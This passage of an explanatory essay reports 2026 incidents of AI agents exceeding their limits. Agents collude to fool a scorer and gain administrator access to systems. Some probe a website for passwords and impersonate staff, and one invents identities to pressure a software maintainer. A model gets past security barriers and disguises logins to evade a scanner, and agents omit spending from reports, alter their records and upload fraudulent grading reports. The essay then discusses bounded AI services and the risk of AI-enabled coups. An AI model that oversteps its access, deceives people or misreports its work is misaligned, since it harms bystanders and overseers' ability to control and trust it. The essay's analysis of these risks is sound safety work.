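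Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* likens the attack to looking for the answer key to an exam. Wijk and colleagues give a different account. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answer for any exercise. They incorrectly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the answer in the wrong way. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face.

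This is stronger evidence for instrumental convergence than the theft of an answer key would be. The agents had many different exercises, and the answer to one would not have helped with the others. They converged on the same intermediate goal of fooling the scorer, which would have helped with every exercise, and pooled their work to reach it.

They also got one another to do work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents who accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Others looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own exercises but might help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they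 wanted to help their peers.

If an AI running a scientific project shares a network with other AI agents, it might similarly enlist them in work that would otherwise need people's agreement.

By the end of the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store. Hindustan Times quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents took over "a big chunk" of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The three investigators can't say how much the agents took over, because their inquiry did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's systems. They spent six days in total at the company. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they say they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

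The best explanation is that the exercises were impossible and the systems had learned a habit of cheating in training. OpenAI's technical report describes persistence as valuable but says it can worsen problems such as reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind Scientist AI, argues that earlier training had probably rewarded cheating whenever the scoring programs failed to detect it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced this kind of behaviour.

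Impossible tasks seem to have had a similar effect in October, this time in an experiment that didn't ask the agents to hack anything. Trajectory Labs, a research company, told about 40 agents to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which draws on a BleepingComputer report, the agents probed Epoch AI's website for administrators' passwords and private grading records. Some impersonated staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents found the real one and returned to it.

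Epoch AI gave the agents a way to message its staff directly and a test page for their requests. In three hours, Epoch AI recorded 487 messages and 36,411 requests. Trajectory Labs says that the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. The agents were told never to give up, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents behave this way by default. It is more informative about what might happen if people asked an AI to find a cure for a disease and told it that failure was not an option.

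### Pressure on a software maintainer

Most of these cases involved computers rather than people. The clearest attempt to win a person's cooperation occurred in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. AISI ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the test. AISI attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI had tested with some misuse protections switched off.

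In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by getting harmful code into a publicly developed software project. A person called a maintainer decides which changes such a project accepts. Out-Law News reports that the agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. According to Scientific American, AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone, but called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

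The maintainer's position resembled a regulator's, since only the maintainer could give the approval the agent needed. The invented identities resemble, on a small scale, the false letters an AI might send to a legislature. This agent chose its own target, whereas the persuasion experiments measured how well AI systems could change the minds of paid volunteers. The agent's failure is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people whose job is to look for mistakes can resist such attempts.

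The case is less alarming than it first appears because AISI had asked the agents to attack something, and human hackers commonly do so by attacking a supplier. According to the institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model realised it was dealing with real people. The agent may have misunderstood the limits of its task and thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, or it may have known the person was real and been willing to deceive a bystander to pass a test.

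A second testing organisation reported similar cases of its own on the same day as AISI. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that some of the attempts to compromise outside systems succeeded.

### Conflicting and forgotten instructions

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI described problems with a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The company had asked it to work on a public benchmark that challenges researchers to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a new way to adjust the speed of learning, which improved the result significantly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them to GitHub, a public site for sharing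 code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results to GitHub.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds that several competitors saw the submission and used the method before the company closed it, and that later record-setting entries cited it.

This began as confusion about which instructions to follow, and the model gained nothing for itself by posting. But a person who had to spend an hour getting past a security barrier would normally realise that their employer didn't want the results published. The model's mistake about its permission also can't explain why it treated the barrier as a technical problem.

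Elsewhere in the same account, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised its login details. It said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's tokens left the spending out of its report, so agents don't conceal such actions consistently.

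OpenAI paused access to the long-running model and found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as they worked. Training the model to remember them better kept it within its limits for longer. The company also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared, started exploring others, and tried but failed to access some that belonged to other employees.

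Forgetting an instruction is a simpler fault than wanting power, and better training may largely correct it. It still matters for research, because a project that lasts for months gives an AI many more chances to forget what it isn't allowed to touch.

### Why a clean report is weak evidence

Many research systems have produced results without any public report of misconduct. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a system from Edison Scientific that analyses data, searches the literature and forms hypotheses for up to 12 hours at a time. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. Its users estimated that a 20-cycle run did as much work as six months of their own research, and found that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles.

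Such steady returns would give a maximiser a strong reason to want more cycles. But people supplied the dataset and the question, and Kosmos worked by analysing data and reading papers. A system like this has few ways to acquire resources, and researchers who measure accuracy and productivity may never check whether it tried.

Similarly, the long-running OpenAI model that got onto GitHub had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's account does not link this result to any of the misconduct it describes. This fits the idea that mathematics gives an AI less reason to take resources, but OpenAI described only a selection of examples.

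Even when people monitor AI systems, they can take a long time to notice this behavior, and they may not stop it when they do. OpenAI found the spending from the stranger's wallet 91 days after it happened, when it audited old runs. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen an agent using the message board a month before the alert.

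Companies don't always publish what they know. In September, outside researchers reported that agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German programming wiki that had been almost inactive for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. Fortune (2026) says the company confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI then created a voluntary public list of incidents, which contained 19 by mid-October. Most of those incidents happened months before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them.

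This behavior is also easy to miss in a small number of runs. Suppose that a research system takes something without permission in about 8% of its runs, as agents did in AISI's test. A team that could notice every incident would still have an 18% chance of seeing none in 20 independent runs. If it noticed only half of the incidents, the chance would rise to 43%.

The published incidents can also make such behavior look more common than it is. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs produced the 19 cases on its list, so they could be a tiny fraction of the total. AISI's figure of 10 runs in 122 is more useful because it includes the runs in which nothing happened, but it comes from hacking challenges, and there is no comparable figure for drug design or fusion research.

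### Do more capable systems take more?

Newer systems have got past obstacles that stopped older ones. OpenAI says that its previous models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into restrictions. In the benchmark, earlier models had also tried to submit their results to GitHub, but they gave up when they couldn't find a way out. Because they were less capable, it had not been apparent that they would follow the wrong instruction too.

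AISI's results are more mixed. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The five remaining models took none. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both among the most advanced models, so differences in training may matter as much as differences in ability.

What people expect from future systems depends partly on how they explain today's cases. Zvi Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's July examples as early forms of instrumental convergence, and doubts that monitoring will keep working as models get better at escaping. If he is right, any system that plans well enough will take what it needs whenever doing so helps it achieve its goals. Bengio's explanation suggests that companies could reduce the behaviour by no longer rewarding it, and OpenAI's success with retraining gives this some support. But OpenAI introduced better training and closer monitoring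 together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. In November, the company disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that training the agent to resist malicious instructions caused this, but isn't sure.

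Much of what researchers know about these cases comes from the reasoning the agents wrote down. The agents at Hugging Face altered parts of some of their records, and Wijk and colleagues found small changes of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to trick the automated scorer, not the people who might read the records later. A more capable system might take those readers into account too, and investigators would then learn less from its written reasoning. It might also understand more reliably what people have and haven't permitted. We can't tell from today's incidents which of these differences would matter more.

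These cases also provide little evidence about whether an AI would accumulate resources for later. The agents on the ExploitGym exercises worked for less than a week, and the model with the trading app had no use for tokens once it had paid the fees. An AI that spent ten years developing a drug could use spare money or computing power at many points, so it would have much more to gain from building a reserve.

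## Who holds the resources if the AI does not?

When an AI's task is only to produce a design, companies and governments hold the money, laboratories and permits needed for the rest of the project. Dividing the work into small tasks with fixed budgets can keep any one AI system from controlling a whole project. But this doesn't restrain whoever owns all the systems, and competition gives owners a reason to let the AI do more.

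### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler sets out a detailed proposal for dividing projects in this way. He argues that nobody needs to build a single agent with a broad goal such as curing cancer, because people could get the same abilities from many separate AI services, each of which performs one task and delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

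Drexler accepts that agents with open-ended goals about the future have reason to gather resources. But Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and a more intelligent version wouldn't need a broader goal. Gathering resources would slow the translation down, so developers who optimise a service for speed and quality will tend to remove it.

Drexler applies this to Soares's example of an AI that kidnaps people to cure cancer. Biomedical research already consists of many jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, allocating money and reviewing other people's proposals. Different AI systems could take these over one by one, and Drexler finds it hard to see why developers would train one system to do them all as a single task. Laws and ethical rules already require people to oversee investments, experiments on living subjects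 and medical treatment, so he counts oversight as part of the job.

The incidents of 2026 show a gap in this argument. The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's test tokens had a small task with an obvious end. A short task gives an AI no reason to stockpile resources for later, but it may still need something now that nobody has provided. People would therefore have to give each service enough to finish its task, or train it to stop and report that it has run out.

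Somebody also has to coordinate the services. Drexler expects AI to automate management as well as technical work, but a service that directed all the others and was judged by the project's success would have much the same goal as the agent he wants to avoid. He would leave strategic decisions to people. They usually have time to think about these decisions, as they would not when guiding a missile, and a system that can make an excellent choice can also offer people several excellent options.

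### A fusion plant in five parts

A company that wanted to build a fusion plant this way might give AI services the roles below. The limits are illustrative.

| Role | What the AI does | What it may use | Who signs off | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Proposes parts that meet a written specification | $5 million of computing over six months | Chief engineer | Drawings and predicted performance, to all the other roles |
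| Testing | Chooses tests of sample parts and analyses the results | 200 hours on test machines and $50,000 of materials each quarter | Head of the laboratory | All results, including failures, to design, licensing and the regulator |
| Purchasing | Compares suppliers and places small orders | $10,000 an order, up to $1 million a month | Finance director, for anything larger | Prices and delivery dates, to design and construction |
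| Licensing | Drafts the safety case and answers to questions | $1 million of computing over a year, with no direct contact with officials | Head of safety, then the regulator | The regulator's questions, to design and testing |
| Construction | Schedules work and compares parts with the drawings | Workers and machines already on site, within a weekly plan | Site manager | Faults and delays, to design and purchasing |

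Suppose the purchasing service finds that suppliers can deliver only half the superconducting tape the design needs. A single agent responsible for connecting the plant to the grid by 2035 would have reason to buy up other customers' tape, or to exaggerate the project's progress so that investors would pay for a new tape factory. The purchasing service, by contrast, reports the shortage and its task ends. The company's managers then decide whether to wait, pay for more production or ask for a design that uses less tape. If they ask for a new design, the design service starts a new task with a lower limit on tape.

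The plant needs just as much tape as before. The managers might even try to corner the market themselves, but the decision would be theirs, and other people could hold them responsible for it.

If the purchasing service had a limit only on the size of each order, it could buy a $500,000 machine in 50 pieces. The monthly limit caps total spending, and a finance director who sees all the orders together might ask why 50 of them went to one supplier. A reward for avoiding delays would give the service a reason to spend the full $1 million every month and keep the spare parts.

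The testing service sends its results straight to the regulator because a design service that handled them first could leave out the failures. The licensing service gets the regulator's technical questions, but doesn't need information about which reviewers are sympathetic. Drexler would also have people score advice by how well it would work if they followed it, so that a service can't raise its score by making people more likely to follow its advice.

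The services could still work together against the people in charge. Drexler thinks this is easy to prevent if there are many systems with different knowledge and objectives, they can't see one another's decisions, and some have the job of criticising the others' answers. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that having many systems offers little protection by itself. The agents involved had similar tasks and could read one another's plans, and Drexler says both conditions make collusion easier. A fusion company would therefore need to train its testing and design services differently and let them exchange only the documents in the table.

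Separation also makes the work slower. The licensing service might pass a regulator's question about a magnet to design, which requests a test, receives the result and sends back an answer. If each of these four handovers took a week, the answer would take four weeks. Answering the 800 questions about ITER's safety report one at a time would then take more than 60 years, though answering them in eight batches of 100 would take about 32 weeks.

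### Why owners may want agents anyway

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2016) argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act. Customers want results, and a person who has to approve every step eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, speeding up everything else cannot make the process more than twice as fast.

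Gwern also doubts that the person will remain useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the software to catch errors. Later, players chose between moves that the software suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A finance director who approves hundreds of sensible orders could similarly stop reading them, and the approval step would then delay orders without protecting the company.

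According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are already trying to make their systems act more like agents because users want this and it makes business sense.

The AI's own advice could add to the pressure to give it control of resources. *Tools want to become agents*, an online post, describes people asking a tool AI for the best plan that uses only the resources they already have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more useful than anything else they own. An AI asked for the quickest way to build a fusion plant could honestly recommend putting it in charge of purchasing.

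Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. Suppose engineers want to find the best of 1,024 temperatures for treating a metal, and each test shows only whether the temperature was too high or too low. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result needs about ten tests, because every result halves the remaining range. If people fix the list of tests in advance, they may need more than 1,000 to be sure of finding the answer. Real experiments are rarely this simple, but Gwern cites gains of 50% or more for one kind of adaptive design over dividing the tests equally.

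Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match a tool when actions don't help and beat it when they do. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The proof also compares only performance, leaving out any damage the agent does while learning.

The argument about learning is a good reason to let an AI choose experiments, but a much weaker one for letting it control money. The testing service in the fusion example can use its 200 hours in any order, so it gets most of the benefit Gwern describes without being able to buy a laboratory. The case is harder when the most informative experiment requires building an expensive new machine, such as SPARC. The AI can explain why the machine would be worth building, but investors have to agree to pay for it.

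Gwern's argument about sales is harder to answer. A company that lets an AI place every order may finish its plant sooner than a cautious rival if nothing goes wrong. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the spread of agents, but he thinks "the pressure will always be there".

### What AI may decide in research today

Official plans for AI in American science give it a growing role in experiments but leave budgets to people. The Genesis Mission, led by the US Department of Energy, aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. President Trump's executive order establishing it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), calls for a shared platform where AI agents can explore designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows. The order also gave the energy secretary 240 days to review which robotic laboratories and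 production facilities could let AI direct experiments and manufacturing.

Under the order, the energy secretary proposes the scientific problems and the president's science adviser reviews them. Officials must set up procedures to vet the platform's users, and the programme can spend only what Congress provides. The order doesn't authorise an AI to spend money or sign a contract.

Darío Gil, who leads the programme, wants AI systems to do much more of the research. In a February talk covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), he described systems that could form hypotheses, design experiments, run simulations and analyse the results.

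The government has begun paying for some of this, awarding $159 million to 12 projects in October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a "digital twin" of SPARC, a computer model for simulating the machine and improving how it runs. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will lead work on a platform that can design particle accelerators and run them autonomously. Another project will develop an assistant that helps operate and tune a machine for separating rare isotopes, which should free hundreds of hours of research time a year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026).

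An AI that runs a particle accelerator would control very expensive equipment without owning it. It might adjust the magnets faster than any human operator could, while a committee of scientists still decided whose experiment got the beam. Drexler recommends a similar division between quick tactical decisions and slower strategic ones.

AI work in biology follows a similar pattern. Insilico Medicine's AI proposed molecules for its lung drug, and GPT-5 chose mixtures for Ginkgo Bioworks' robots to test, but choosing what to test does not give an AI the freedom to buy it. Amodei's vision goes considerably further, with an AI that also orders materials.

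Formal permissions are also a poor guide to what a system can do, as the incidents at OpenAI showed. For example, a purchasing limit works only if the AI can't access other people's accounts.

### How much time does human approval take?

The longest official approvals would take just as long if an AI ran the whole project. In Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, the FDA's final review takes 16 of the 117 months from the start of laboratory and animal tests to approval, or about 14%. ITER waited 32 months for its nuclear licence, about 7% of the 38 years between its 2001 design and its planned start with deuterium and tritium. Manufacturers were already making superconductors for its magnets during the wait, so the licence probably delayed the project by less than 32 months.

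Leaving decisions to people within the company adds much less. Suppose managers take two weeks to decide whether a drug should move on after each of four stages: the laboratory and animal tests and the three phases of trials. Those eight weeks add less than 2% to the 117 months. An AI that could decide instantly would still have to wait for patients to enrol and for the drug to take effect.

Waiting for approval slows work far more in a fast laboratory. If robots finish a round of experiments in a day and then wait a day for permission to start the next, they work at half speed. The delay also depends on how much each approval covers. Approving the six rounds of the Ginkgo experiment at a day each would take six days. Approving each of the 36,000 mixtures separately, at one minute each, would take a person 600 hours, or 15 working weeks.

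People could approve a budget and a list of permitted materials for a robotic laboratory, then let the AI choose the individual tests. They could require separate approval for giving a drug to patients or starting construction, where mistakes do more harm and a two-week delay matters little. This wouldn't suit every laboratory, because an experiment can be quick and cheap but still dangerous, as with some work on viruses.

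If AI cut the time for everything except the FDA's review from 101 months to 20, the review would make up 44% of the total. A company would then have a stronger reason to press for a quicker review, whether or not it let an AI run the project.

### What the owners gain

Drexler expects organisations that use bounded AI services to pursue the same intermediate goals that an AI agent might, such as acquiring resources. Extra resources improve a project's chance of success as much for a company as for an AI. Companies can also get them in ways that an AI with a spending limit can't, such as borrowing, buying a competitor or lobbying for a subsidy.

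Governments and companies are already dividing up the gains from AI in science. The Department of Energy's partners in the Genesis Mission include Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. The White House order requires policies on who will own and license inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. Others worry that the programme will take resources from the rest of science. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, notes that Gil, the mission's chief, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it.

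*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a much more extreme danger, that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country illegally. People who try this have usually needed soldiers, officials and other supporters, any of whom could refuse. Advanced AI could do much of the supporters' work instead. The head of a government or an AI company might direct a workforce of AI systems that are loyal only to that person. Somebody might also build secret loyalties into systems that an army or a ministry later adopts, or a small group might keep the best systems for planning, cyberattacks and weapons design to itself.

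The general-purpose systems that might design a cancer drug or a fusion plant could also help someone stage a coup, because they could write malicious software or plan a campaign. The drug or the plant itself would be of little use for that. Automating research would also remove some of the people who can object to a project. If ITER's managers did something seriously wrong, many of the people at its site could resign or talk to a journalist. A company that did the same work with AI services and robots would have far fewer people who could do so.

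Dividing a project among AI services doesn't solve this problem. In the fusion example, the chief engineer, the finance director, the site manager, the safety head and the laboratory head all work for the same company. If its chief executive tells them to approve something, only the regulator is independent enough to refuse.

Sceptics can reply that societies already know how to restrain powerful owners. Courts can fine a company or break it up, patents expire, and voters can remove a government. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, and Medicare refused to pay for aducanumab, which made the approved drug almost worthless to Biogen. These checks seem adequate for a company that owns one cure or one kind of power plant, because such a company would have about as much power as other companies with a valuable patent.

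These checks are less reassuring when a company or state has AI that can do most kinds of skilled work. Judges, inspectors and civil servants have to apply them, and Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who no longer need those people's cooperation. They recommend rules against using AI to seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems so that no small group has exclusive access.

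A fusion project could do a modest version of this by having an independent laboratory hold the test data and an outside auditor review large orders. Sharing the AI system itself would weaken the owner's control over the technology, but it is riskier because more people could ask for a design like Wentworth's garage generator, which anybody could turn into a bomb.
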